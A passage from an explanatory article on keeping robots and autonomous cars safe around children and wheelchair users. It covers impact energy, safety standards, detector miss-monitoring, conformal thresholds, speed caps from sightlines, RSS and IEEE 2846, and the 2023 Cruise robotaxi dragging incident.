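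Low mass also helps, although less than one might expect. When a robot of mass M hits a person of mass m who is free to move, the most energy that can go into deforming their bodies is:

energy = ½ × [mM ÷ (m + M)] × speed²

For a 15-kilogram child, the term in brackets is 3.2 kilograms if the robot weighs 4 kilograms, 12 if it weighs 60 and 13.5 if it weighs 133. Increasing the robot's weight from 60 to 133 kilograms therefore adds only about 12% to the energy, while doubling its speed quadruples it. Paez-Granados and Billard found the same pattern in a computer model of head impacts, where extra mass made little difference above 20 kilograms and the risk fell substantially only when the robot weighed less than 10.

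If the child is against a wall and can't move away, the robot's full mass replaces the term in brackets, so a 60-kilogram robot delivers five times as much energy as it would to a child who is free to move. The robot can also keep pushing the child against the wall. Homes are full of walls and furniture, so a home robot needs limits on both its speed and how hard its motors can push.

Soft covers help at any weight. In the same model, a rubber surface cut peak head acceleration by up to 82% compared with harder plastics.

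### What the standards cover

The main standard for these robots is ISO 13482. In June 2026, the 2014 edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*, was still in force. It covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist people and robots that carry them. Its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. The draft also covers commercial service robots and addresses the conditions under which a robot may touch a person.

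The 2014 edition covers children, because it describes robots for users "irrespective of age or capability". A parent cannot learn from that phrase how hard a certified robot may hit a toddler. A buyer should ask the maker which body sizes it assumed and which parts of the body it expected the robot to touch.

The best-known limits on contact between robots and people were written for factories. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for industrial robots that work beside people, limits a robot's speed so that a collision stays below a pain threshold. ISO has merged it into its main industrial robot standard, ISO 10218, according to The Robot Report, a trade publication. ISO has also been drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must balance to stay upright. Both standards are for workplaces, where the people are adults. The Robot Report has noted that putting humanoids in homes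 with children and pets differs from using them around trained staff.

### Would limits for adults protect a toddler?

A robot's bumper that strikes an adult on the shin may strike a three-year-old in the chest, so a force the adult can tolerate could be dangerous for the child.

In crash tests, Paez-Granados and Billard drove a wheeled mobility device into an adult dummy and a child dummy. The device weighs 60 kilograms, about as much as some delivery robots, and weighed 133 kilograms with an adult dummy on board. The child dummy was one metre tall, weighed 15 kilograms and represented a child aged three to five.

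| Impact speed | HIC for the child's head | Chance of serious injury to the child's chest | Chance of a broken shin for the adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 10 | Not significant | 8% |
| 1.5 m/s | 44 | Not significant | 15% |
| 3.1 m/s | 549 | 32% (60 kg) or 51% (133 kg) | 33% |

When the machines hit the child dummy at 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, the impact was not enough to cause serious head or chest injuries. At about twice that speed, the heavier machine had an even chance of seriously injuring a child's chest. The chest estimates are uncertain because researchers have little injury data for young children and the tests could not measure damage to internal organs.

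Slow impacts can still knock people over. The child dummy's fall would have caused a serious head injury in 7 of 14 trials, and the adult dummy's in one of three. The dummies could not catch themselves as a healthy adult might, so these results are worst cases, though they are more realistic for toddlers and frail older people. The risk of a broken shin from the first impact is also 1.9 times as high for women over 70.

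It is hard to believe their model's prediction that a robot moving at 0.15 metres per second could give a small child a concussion by hitting the head. A head reaches that speed by falling about one millimetre, and toddlers bump their heads much harder than that every day. The crash tests, which produced very low HIC scores at 1.0 metre per second, are the better guide.

The model's limit for skull fractures is more plausible. It is a combined speed of 1.41 metres per second, at which the estimated risk for children aged 3 to 12 is 5%. If a child walks towards a robot at 1 metre per second, the robot can therefore move at no more than about 0.4 metres per second. NEO's listed walking speed is 1.4 metres per second, so a child walking towards it would bring the combined speed above the limit, although NEO's padding should make the impact softer than the model assumes.

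Some laws allow speeds much higher than those in the crash tests. Han and colleagues note that Pennsylvania lets delivery robots travel at up to 12 mph and weigh up to 500 pounds before loading. A robot that hit someone at 12 mph would carry three times the energy of the robot in the fastest crash test, even if it weighed the same.

None of these tests covers a crawling infant, who weighs less than the child dummy and whose head is close to the height of a low bumper. A robot maker that wants to sell to families with babies would have to test with a smaller dummy posed on its hands and knees.

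## Recognising when the machine may have missed someone

A car or robot can slow down when it may have missed someone, but it needs something to trigger that caution. A low confidence score can't be the trigger when the detector misses a person completely, because the detector scores only the objects it detects. If it doesn't detect a child, the planner receives the same output as it would for an empty road.

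In *TRIM*, Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) showed that a detector's confidence scores can be a poor guide to whether it has missed someone. They ran a lidar detector on nuScenes and recorded whether it missed any road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car. They then tried to predict these misses from the highest confidence score in each frame, treating a low score as a warning. This gave an AUROC of 0.44, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUROC is the chance that a monitor rates a random frame with a miss as more suspicious than a random frame without one. The likely reason for the low result is that frames with misses contain more objects, and the detector finds at least one of them easily.

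A trigger can catch a complete miss only if it uses something besides the detector's final output, such as earlier images, another sensor or the car's location. Confidence scores are still useful for people the detector picks up with low confidence.

### Low and unstable scores

A developer can use two thresholds instead of one. The car might treat any mark scoring above 0.5 as a person, and any mark between 0.1 and 0.5 as a reason for caution. A wheelchair user who scores 0.34 would then still affect how the car drives. A score that jumps from 0.6 to 0.2 and back within three images is also a warning, because people don't appear and disappear that quickly.

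This approach may matter most in bad weather. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* found that distant pedestrians in simulated fog got lower confidence scores, which fell further as the fog thickened. The detector picked up pedestrians with darker skin or larger bodies but gave them relatively low scores, although the simulation had only one type of pedestrian for each skin tone. A car that uses low-scoring detections will be more careful around these people.

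### Calibration by group

To choose the lower threshold, a developer needs to know what a low score means. In a well-calibrated detector, 10% of the marks that score 0.10 are really people. But this can be true overall and false for one group, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. These invented results are for 1,000 marks that all scored 0.10:

| Marks | Number | Really people | Share |
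|---|---|---|---|
| Adult-sized | 900 | 72 | 8% |
| Child-sized | 100 | 28 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

The detector is perfectly calibrated overall, but for child-sized marks it is overconfident that nobody is there. If the car slows down only when the detector's estimated chance of a person is at least 20%, it will ignore all 1,000 marks, including the child-sized ones it should have slowed for.

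A detector can also be overconfident that a person is there. If only 70% of child-sized detections with a score of 0.9 are people, the machine will stop unnecessarily more often rather than miss people.

The table sorts marks by size because a false mark has no age. Size is also a known source of calibration error. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) found that this error varied with a box's position and size, and *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021) found that confidence bias related to box size makes detectors less accurate. Distant adults have small boxes too, so an auditor should sort marks by estimated height in metres, not in pixels.

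Calibration can differ between groups in other kinds of data. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared a model's confidence with its accuracy for groups defined by ethnicity and education. The model was overconfident by 1.7 percentage points for one group and 11.6 for another.

### Choosing a threshold with conformal prediction

Even a well-calibrated score doesn't tell a developer how many people a threshold will miss. Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a stated error rate, using held-out examples, which are labelled examples that the detector did not learn from. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the general method. Applied to children, it has three steps:

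1. Record the detector's score for each of n held-out children, counting a child with no mark as zero.
2. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α. For 99% coverage, meaning that the car keeps its marks for 99% of children, α is 0.01.
3. Set the threshold at the kth lowest score, where k is α × (n + 1), rounded down. Keep every mark that scores at least this much.

Suppose there are 99 held-out children, so k is 1 and the threshold is their lowest score. When the car meets a new child, each of the 100 children is equally likely to have the lowest score, so the chance that the new child scores below the threshold is at most 1 in 100.

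With only 98 held-out children, the chance that a new child scores below all of them could be 1 in 99, slightly more than 1%. Even the lowest score in the sample can't guarantee 99% coverage, so the method sets no finite threshold. The car would have to keep every possible mark, as if a child could be anywhere. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the general rule that a finite threshold needs at least 1/α − 1 examples, where α is the allowed miss rate.

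| Target coverage | Held-out people needed from the group | People to search if 1% belong to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 900 |
| 95% | 19 | 1,900 |
| 99% | 99 | 9,900 |
| 99.9% | 999 | 99,900 |

With about 41 children, Brandão's audit could support a guarantee of at most 97.6%. Repeated images of the same child would count as one example.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that with too few examples from a group, any fixed rule that is always valid and uses only that group's data must choose the most cautious setting, even if the detector found every held-out person with a perfect score. Developers can pool similar groups, as *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) does with classes of image. For example, they might combine users of wheelchairs and mobility scooters, but the guarantee would then cover the two groups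 together, not each group separately.

#### Why the minimum is not enough

With 99 children and a 99% target, the threshold is the lowest score any child received. If the detector missed a child completely, that score is zero and the threshold is useless. With 999 children and the same target, the threshold is the tenth-lowest score, so the method still works with up to nine complete misses.

The 99% is also an average over all the samples a developer might have drawn. For any particular sample of 99 children, the true coverage has about a 14% chance of being below 98% and a 5% chance of being below 97%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) warns about this problem, and Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples for most purposes.

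#### One threshold or several

A threshold based on everyone together guarantees coverage only on average. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. A method that is always right about group A and always wrong about group B would still have 90% coverage.

Separate thresholds solve this only if the machine can determine which one to use. A car can't apply a threshold for children to something it hasn't recognised as a child. The safe solution is to calculate a threshold for each group and use the lowest for everyone. This preserves every group's guarantee but causes more false stops.

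Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how many false alarms such guarantees can cause. They set separate thresholds for different weather and light so that a camera detector would miss no more than 20% of objects on average. Depending on the conditions, this produced between 1.6 and 117 false alarms per image. The detector was trained on general photographs, so one trained for driving would probably do better. Even with almost no threshold, the detector they tested missed 11% to 18% of the objects.

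Taylor and colleagues note in their review that several conformal methods guarantee only that the box or label is right for objects the detector has already found, so these methods do not count the objects it misses. In *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) calibrate the confidence threshold itself, so undetected objects count as errors. Anyone judging a claim of "99% coverage" should check whether it counts an undetected person as a failure.

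#### New cases must resemble the held-out ones

The guarantee assumes that the new cases and the held-out ones are exchangeable, as if someone had shuffled them together and picked at random. This assumption fails if the held-out children walked in daylight and the new ones are trick-or-treating after dark. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear days to limit misses to 20%, but found that it missed 28% to 36% of objects at night.

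Failures can also cluster. In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used the method to calibrate a driver-warning system on examples of dangerous situations. They explain that the guarantee applies to each situation separately, which may satisfy one driver but is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. If a costume becomes popular one Halloween, many cars could miss people wearing it on the same evening. However, they found that warning failures were not highly correlated in two real driving datasets.

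### Tracks that vanish or change class

A person the car is tracking can't disappear from an open road. If the track ends there, rather than behind a parked van or at the edge of the camera's view, the detector has probably lost them.

The car should respond to missed detections before the track ends, though. In a worked example from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. A trigger that waits for the track to end would use up nine of the fourteen images available. Triggering after two or three misses leaves more time but causes more false alarms.

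Changes in how the system labels an object are another sign that it may have missed someone. In the Tempe crash, a rule that slowed the car after two changes of label would have triggered 4.2 seconds before impact, while there was still time to stop.

Both triggers work only for people the detector has already found. A child who steps out from behind a car has no track to lose, and neither does someone detected too intermittently to start one. A consistently wrong label also gives no warning, because the track looks stable.

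### Disagreement between sensors

If lidar detects something where the camera detects nothing, one of them is wrong, and the car can slow down without knowing which. *HALO* (2025) describes an autonomous racing car's safety system that combines two lidar methods with radar. The radar can detect obstacles too far away to appear in the lidar data, but any of the three methods can miss an obstacle or report one that isn't there.

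Comparing sensors does not help when they all miss the same person, which is more likely for a small child. These figures are invented:

| | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Only one misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 adults | 10 | 10 | 1 | 18 |
| 100 children | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |

At least one sensor misses 19 of the adults and 40 of the children. Comparing the sensors reveals 18 of the cases involving adults, but only 20 of those involving children. An auditor should therefore measure how often all the sensors miss the same person, separately for each group, because the sensors' individual miss rates can't show this.

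This trigger also depends on keeping camera-only detections, which some fusion systems discard.

### Detecting any solid object

A car can avoid hitting an object without identifying it. *A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (2025) describes a car that runs a simple check on its lidar data alongside a trained detector. The software removes the ground points, groups the rest into clusters, and compares the clusters with the detector's results. It tracks any unmatched cluster as an "unknown object". *ADAPT* (2025) uses similar clustering on an autonomous forklift, which stops if an object is in its path.

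This is probably the best trigger for people with unusual shapes. It works the same way for someone in a dinosaur suit, a person travelling backward in a wheelchair and a fallen tree, and needs no training images of any of them. It can also run separately from the main system. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a rover whose safety monitor uses only lidar, so a fault in the camera software can't affect it.

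Clustering lidar points is a less reliable way to detect people who are small or low to the ground. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, the rows of points are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres. About six rows fall on a child 1.1 metres tall, but only one or two on someone lying down. If the software removes ground points imprecisely, it may remove that person too. It may also group a child standing against a parked car with the car, leaving no separate object to track.

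Height limits need checking for the same reason. The rover's software ignores points more than half a metre above the ground because the rover can pass underneath them. A taller robot with the same setting could hit someone leaning over a table.

Solid-object checks also cause false stops, because lidar can pick up steam, spray and drifting leaves. If developers respond by requiring more points in each cluster, they make the check less sensitive to distant children.

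### Unfamiliar images

Another approach, called out-of-distribution detection, is to measure how much an image differs from the detector's training data and trigger caution when the difference is large. However, an unfamiliar image is not a reliable sign of a missed person, because a detector may find everyone in a strange scene and miss a child on an ordinary street.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether methods for finding unfamiliar images can predict when a detector will miss a person. On everyday photographs, three standard methods had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than guessing.

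The team then trained a monitor on examples of the detector's misses. It compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and treats a mismatch as a warning. Its AUROC was 0.93. The detector found 84.5% of people in the photographs the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all the photographs. Part of this improvement may come from rejecting crowded scenes, where the detector is more likely to miss at least one person.

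The monitor helped less with unusual images. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, it only raised the share of people found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Running DINO on every image also takes extra computing time, which a car may not have.

### Monitors that read the detector's internal signals

Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, built a faster monitor that uses only the detector's own internal layers. In tests with two detectors on two driving datasets, its AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.91, and it failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the images that contained a miss. In the test with the 3% result, the AUROC was 0.72, so the monitor must also have raised a false alarm on at least a quarter of the images without a miss.

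Yatbaz and colleagues did something similar for lidar, using four frames in a row instead of one. This raised the AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.70. The table shows the false alarms from their best monitor:

| Frames with a miss that the monitor catches | False alarms among frames without a miss |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |

About 15% of the frames contained a miss. At the 80% setting, the monitor would flag about 550 of every 1,000 frames, but only about 120 of those would contain a miss. A car that braked at every alarm would hardly move, so Yatbaz and colleagues recommend combining the monitor with other evidence.

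None of these three papers reports how well its monitor works for children or wheelchair users. A monitor that learns from examples of misses may have the same weakness as the detector, because a dataset with few wheelchair users also contains few missed wheelchair users. The monitors by Keser and Knoll and by Yatbaz and colleagues count missed vehicles along with missed people.

### Schools, stopped buses and balls

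Some triggers don't require any sign of the person. A map and a clock can show that the car is passing a school at drop-off time. A stopped bus or a row of parked cars could hide someone, and a child may follow a ball into the road.

When a detector finds nobody, how much the car should trust that result depends on the context. Suppose a child is in the road on 1 in 10,000 passes along an ordinary street, but on 1 in 100 passes outside a school at drop-off time, and the detector misses 10% of children. When it detects nobody, the chance that a child is there anyway is about 1 in 100,000 on the ordinary street and 1 in 1,000 outside the school, which is a hundred times higher.

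Published tests of these triggers are hard to find. The closest is *AutoAgent0* (2026), which used a vision-language model to supervise a simulated car. In one scene, animals crossed the road and a monitor based on uncertainty never triggered. In another, the car with that monitor hit a pedestrian in its lane. The car supervised by the vision-language model avoided a collision in both scenes. Both are illustrative scenes with visible hazards, so they don't show whether the supervisor would slow down for a child it could not see. With one of the models tested, the system succeeded in 80.5% of the benchmark's scenarios. Developers would also have to check such a supervisor for the biases that Yoldas and colleagues found in language models' decisions to yield.

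Context can also mislead, because a car that is cautious only where children or wheelchair users are expected will be least prepared for them elsewhere. Children play on streets far from any school, and a wheelchair user may be in the road late at night because the sidewalk has no ramp. A ball is a poor cue that a child may be near if the detector can't reliably find something that small.

### Measuring the triggers by group

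Each trigger misses different people, so a car needs several, but their false alarms add up. Five triggers that each cause one false alarm an hour could together cause five an hour. A developer can reserve hard braking for strong evidence and respond to weaker evidence by easing off the accelerator.

The triggers can also help some groups more than others. Suppose a detector misses 5% of adults and 26% of children, and the triggers catch 90% of the missed adults but only 60% of the missed children. The car then overlooks 0.5% of adults and 10.4% of children. The gap has halved, from 21 percentage points to about 10, but children have gone from about five times as likely as adults to be overlooked to about 21 times. An auditor has to collect cases in which the detector missed someone to find this out, and record how often any trigger fired early enough for the car to respond, for each group.

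## Writing the fallback rule

A fallback is the cautious behaviour a machine adopts when it cannot rule out that a person is in or near its path. Requirements for this behaviour are often too vague to check. For example, the EU regulation on approving fully automated vehicles asks for "risk minimising behaviour" when a critical situation could become imminent. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) points out that the regulation doesn't describe this behaviour any further. A car that slowed by only 1 mph outside a school could therefore arguably comply.

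A rule that an auditor can check needs five parts: a trigger, an action, a time limit for starting the action, an exit condition for returning to normal, and an allowed rate of false stops. Without a time limit, a car could comply by braking too late to help. Without an exit condition, it may move off while a person is still there. If the rule sets no allowed rate of false stops, engineers may respond to complaints by raising the threshold until the fallback hardly ever triggers.

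### How likely must a person be?

Suppose a car estimates a probability p that a person is in its path, and must either brake or drive on. Braking when nobody is there does some harm, C_false, and hitting someone does much more, C_hit. For simplicity, assume that braking always prevents the hit and that driving on always causes it if someone is there.

expected cost of braking = (1 − p) × C_false

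expected cost of driving on = p × C_hit

Braking is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which happens when:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_hit)

If hitting a person is 1,000 times worse than a false stop, the car should stop whenever the chance of a person is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%. Detectors normally use far higher confidence thresholds. If the scores are well calibrated, a car that ignores every detection scoring under 0.1 ignores some that have nearly a 10% chance of being a person.

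The ratio of 1,000 is a value judgement, and many people would put it much higher for a child's life. But at a ratio of a million, the threshold would be one in a million, and a car could hardly drive down an ordinary street. Developers can avoid this problem by giving the car milder options than a full stop. Suppose easing off the accelerator is a fiftieth as bad as a false stop and prevents half the harm. At the original ratio of 1,000, easing off is worthwhile above a probability of about 0.004%. The threshold for hard braking rises to about 0.2%, because braking now prevents only the remaining half of the harm.

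With these numbers, a car that detects nobody outside a school at drop-off time should slow down but not stop, since the chance of an undetected child there might be 0.1%.

### Calibration at one in a thousand

The threshold works only if the probability is right. Suppose the software estimates a 0.05% chance that a child-sized mark is a person when the true chance is 0.5%. The car drives on to avoid one false stop, but at a ratio of 1,000, the expected harm of driving on equals that of five false stops. This error can go unnoticed when the software's probabilities are well calibrated overall.

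Small probabilities are also hard to check. To estimate a true rate of one in 1,000 to within about half its value, an auditor needs roughly 15,000 marks, of which about 15 will be people. If only 1% of the marks are child-sized, checking the estimate for children takes about 1.5 million marks.

The threshold can't trigger the fallback when the detector misses a person entirely, so the fallback also needs triggers that don't depend on the detector's scores.

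### A speed cap from sightlines

The same EU regulation requires that if a person steps out from behind an obstruction, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting them. Graubohm and colleagues note that this seems physically impossible in some cases, since a person can step out too close for any car to react. To protect that person, the car has to slow down before anyone appears.

If someone could step out at distance d, the car must be able to stop within d. Solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives the cap, which Graubohm and colleagues also derive:

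speed ≤ √(delay² × braking² + 2 × braking × d) − delay × braking

If someone could step out 4 metres ahead, a car that starts braking after 0.3 seconds and slows at 7 metres per second squared must drive below about 12.7 mph to stop in time. Graubohm and colleagues use more cautious values, a 1-second delay and braking of 6.5 metres per second squared, which lower the maximum speed considerably.

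| Distance at which someone could step out | Cap with a 0.3 s delay | Cap with a 1 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 8.0 mph | 3.9 mph |
| 4 m | 12.7 mph | 7.2 mph |
| 6 m | 16.3 mph | 10.0 mph |
| 12 m | 24.7 mph | 17.0 mph |

Someone hidden behind a parked van could step out at any distance, including right beside the car. Graubohm and colleagues stop applying the cap once the car is close enough to pass before the person could get in front of it. For a car at constant speed, this leads to a simple limit:

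speed ≤ 2 × braking × (sideways gap ÷ person's speed − delay)

The gap is the distance the person must cover to reach the car's path. EU approval tests use a pedestrian moving at 5 km/h, but Graubohm and colleagues point out that even young children can run twice as fast. The table uses the 0.3-second delay.

| Sideways gap | Person walks at 5 km/h | Child runs at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 13 mph | 2 mph |
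| 1.5 m | 24 mph | 8 mph |
| 2 m | 36 mph | 13 mph |

If a developer assumes that everyone moves like the test pedestrian, the car would pass a van at 13 mph, but it would have to crawl to protect a running child. Moving the car a metre farther from the van would let it protect the child at 13 mph. These limits do not prevent every collision. If the car brakes for someone it would otherwise have passed, it may hit them as they step in front, at up to half its original speed.

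Graubohm and colleagues simulated how much such caps would slow a car. The simulated car drove past three large parked recreational vehicles in a narrow street, with a gap of about a third of a metre and a speed limit of 30 km/h (19 mph). When they assumed that pedestrians move at 1.6 metres per second, or about 6 km/h, the car's average speed while passing fell from 19 mph to 6 mph, and the trip took 29 seconds instead of 17. When they assumed black ice, slow reactions and sprinting pedestrians, it took 76 seconds.

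They concluded that crawling past every obstruction is not a suitable solution. They argue that the public should help decide which collisions to accept, or that cities should change streets so that people can't step out right beside traffic. Twelve seconds is a short delay outside a school, but such delays would add up quickly in a city where parked vans line the streets.

Other planners use simpler rules or are cautious in fewer situations. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a simulated car slows gently to 4 metres per second (9 mph) before it reaches a parked obstacle. It brakes if someone emerges and otherwise speeds up afterwards. A fixed speed is easy to check, but it doesn't account for the sideways gap between the car and the obstacle.

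*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) shows why a car should slow early. In its simulation, a stationary vehicle may be hidden just over the crest of a hill. A car with only an emergency safety check braked hard every time, even when nothing was there. A car that planned for a possible hidden vehicle slowed in advance and never needed emergency braking.

Driving slowly makes any car safer, so a fair comparison holds overall speed constant. *OnCue* (2026) compared two simulated drivers this way. One drove at 30% of its normal target speed everywhere, while the other was cautious only near parked vehicles and crossing lanes. *OnCue* tuned the slow driver so that both typically covered the same distance in four seconds when nobody stepped out.

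### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of formal driving rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) defines a safe distance from other road users and a "proper response", usually braking, for when the distance becomes unsafe. It proves that if everyone follows the rules, nobody collides.

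The proof depends on the paper's assumptions about how people behave. One example gives a pedestrian standing on a residential street a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 metres per second squared. The pedestrian moves 25 centimetres before responding and another 25 while stopping, so the car must be able to stay 50 centimetres away. But a toddler chasing a ball may not respond to the car at all, and with the same acceleration would cover 2.25 metres in a second and a half. A wheelchair rolling down a steep driveway may not be able to brake at the assumed rate.

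Where cars have priority, RSS also lets the car assume that a pedestrian on the sidewalk will not suddenly run into the road. If someone does so too close for the car to stop, the car is not responsible under RSS. According to the paper, treating every hidden space as the worst case would lead to unnaturally defensive driving, so the car may also assume that a hidden pedestrian, such as a child behind a parked car, will not jump out.

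A car could therefore follow these rules and still hit a child who runs out from behind a van. Graubohm and colleagues object that RSS is mainly designed to rule out responsibility, which doesn't show that the risk is acceptable. They also find its documents contradictory. A later Mobileye document says the car escapes responsibility only if its average speed from when the person appears until the collision is lower than the person's. That could require driving below 10 km/h (about 6 mph) past parked cars. A company that says it follows RSS should state which version it uses and what values it has chosen.

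### IEEE 2846 and assumptions about movement

The engineering organisation IEEE takes a different approach in its technical standard IEEE 2846. According to an overview (IEEE, 2022), the standard lists which aspects of other people's movement a safety model must put a limit on. For a pedestrian crossing the road, these include top speed, response time and how quickly the person can change direction. The limits should cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and happens at a credible or measurable rate.

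The standard does not set the values, so two companies could both say they had followed it while their cars drove very differently. The overview cites a range of pedestrian speeds from published research, including an average of 1.5 metres per second at a crosswalk and maximums of 4.6 and 12.4 metres per second for people crossing illegally. Under the formula above, with a sideways gap of 2 metres, a car could pass a parked van at 32 mph using the first figure, at 4 mph using the second and not at all using the third.

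IEEE has since amended the standard to cover lane changes and more types of road users. According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the working group's eight voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia. They have relevant expertise, but also an interest in assumptions that let cars drive at normal speeds.

Developers can take the values from recordings. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) used nearly three hours of drone video from a university campus in Aachen, Germany, and set each limit at the most extreme value observed. The top speed for pedestrians crossing the road was 8.24 metres per second, much faster than a young child can run.

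Some of the other limits are hard to believe. The maximum acceleration is 6.45 metres per second squared, more than twice the figure the RSS paper cites for the sprinter Usain Bolt. The maximum rate of turning is 4.4 degrees per second, at which a right-angle turn would take 20 seconds, although a child can turn round in one second. Errors in tracking or processing probably explain both values. If a developer copied the turning limit, the car would not allow for ordinary behaviour.

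Where the data is recorded also matters. A campus on weekdays probably has few small children, and the dataset has no separate class for wheelchair users. A developer could record people outside schools, clinics and care homes, and publish separate limits for children and for users of each kind of mobility aid. The limits should also allow for people who change their minds. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) simulated pedestrians who hesitate, stop halfway, turn back, speed up suddenly or rush out from behind an obstacle. It would be useful to add someone travelling backward in a wheelchair to such a simulation.

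### Recognise children, or treat everyone as a child?

A car can give children more room if it recognises them. *VLM-VPI* (Pu, Xie and Liu, 2026) tested this in a driving simulator. One AI model described the camera image, and another used the description and recent movements to judge the pedestrian's age group and whether they would yield to the car. If the pedestrian seemed unlikely to yield, the car braked harder as the distance shrank. For children, Pu and colleagues multiplied the braking distances by 1.4.

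| Braking | Starts for an adult at | Starts for a child at |
|---|---|---|
| Mild (0.2 g) | 18.7 m | 26.2 m |
| Moderate (0.4 g) | 14.0 m | 19.6 m |
| Heavy (0.7 g) | 9.4 m | 13.1 m |
| Emergency (1.0 g) | 4.7 m | 6.6 m |

A conflict meant that the car and pedestrian came within two seconds of colliding at their current speeds. In 60 scenarios with children, conflicts fell from 10 with the adult distances to 4 with the longer ones. Raising the factor to 1.6 reduced them to 3. For people over 65, a factor of 1.2 cut conflicts from 11 to 5.

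The numbers are so small that a drop from 10 to 4 would fall just short of statistical significance if the runs were independent, although comparing the same scenarios in pairs could give a firmer result. Also, the car didn't consult the AI models until the pedestrian was within 15 metres, so the mild braking that should start at 26 metres for a child could never happen.

The main objection is that the extra margin depends on a classification that tends to fail. Ma and colleagues found that detectors often label children as adults, in which case the children get the shorter distances. If a car recognised only half of the children in these 60 scenarios, it would have about 7 conflicts instead of 4.

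The simulation doesn't show that the car needs to recognise children. All the pedestrians followed the simulator's standard walking behaviour, whatever their age, so the simulated children were no more erratic than the adults. The improvement came from braking earlier, so using the longer distances for everyone should protect children just as well.

That would make the car more cautious around many people who don't need it. If 5% of pedestrians are children, the car would use the longer distances for 19 adults for every child. But at 20 mph, starting heavy braking at 13.1 metres instead of 9.4 means braking only about 0.4 seconds sooner.

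On slow streets, treating every unidentified person as the most vulnerable is the better rule. Recognition can still add margin, for example by making the car wait longer for someone with a white cane. If developers use it only this way, a wrong label never makes the car less careful than its basic rule. On faster roads, where the extra distance is a bigger drawback, a developer might reduce the margin for people whom the software confidently identifies as adults. The developer should then measure how often the software confidently labels children as adults.

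### When the fallback causes the injury

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then pulled over with her trapped underneath, dragging her 20 feet. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from reports that Cruise commissioned.

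| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −7.9 to −5.3 | The woman crosses the robotaxi's lane while it speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
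| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote workers connect to the car |
| 8.8 | It stops for good |

Cruise had designed the second movement as a safety measure. It programmed its cars to reach a minimal risk condition after a collision, meaning a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. For a minor collision, that could mean pulling out of traffic. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. The car's body had blocked much of the lidar's view of the woman, so the software estimated her position poorly.

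The robotaxi might have gone as far as 100 feet, but it stopped earlier because a wheel was slipping against her legs, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

Part of the fallback worked. Although the software was no longer reliably tracking a pedestrian just before the impact, it braked for an unidentified object, treating it as a possible person. But the report's analysis found that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided the contact.

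Pulling over is reasonable after a scraped bumper, so the fault was in the condition for moving again. The car waited only a twentieth of a second. Koopman argues that before a car moves after a collision, it should locate every nearby pedestrian, including anyone who might be underneath. This car had been tracking a woman a few seconds earlier and could not locate her, which alone should have kept it from moving.

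### The costs of stopping

Koopman suggests that criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have influenced Cruise's design. The company had good reason to worry about this, because its stalled cars had blocked streets in San Francisco and interfered with emergency responders. A stopped car that delays an ambulance can also lead to a death.

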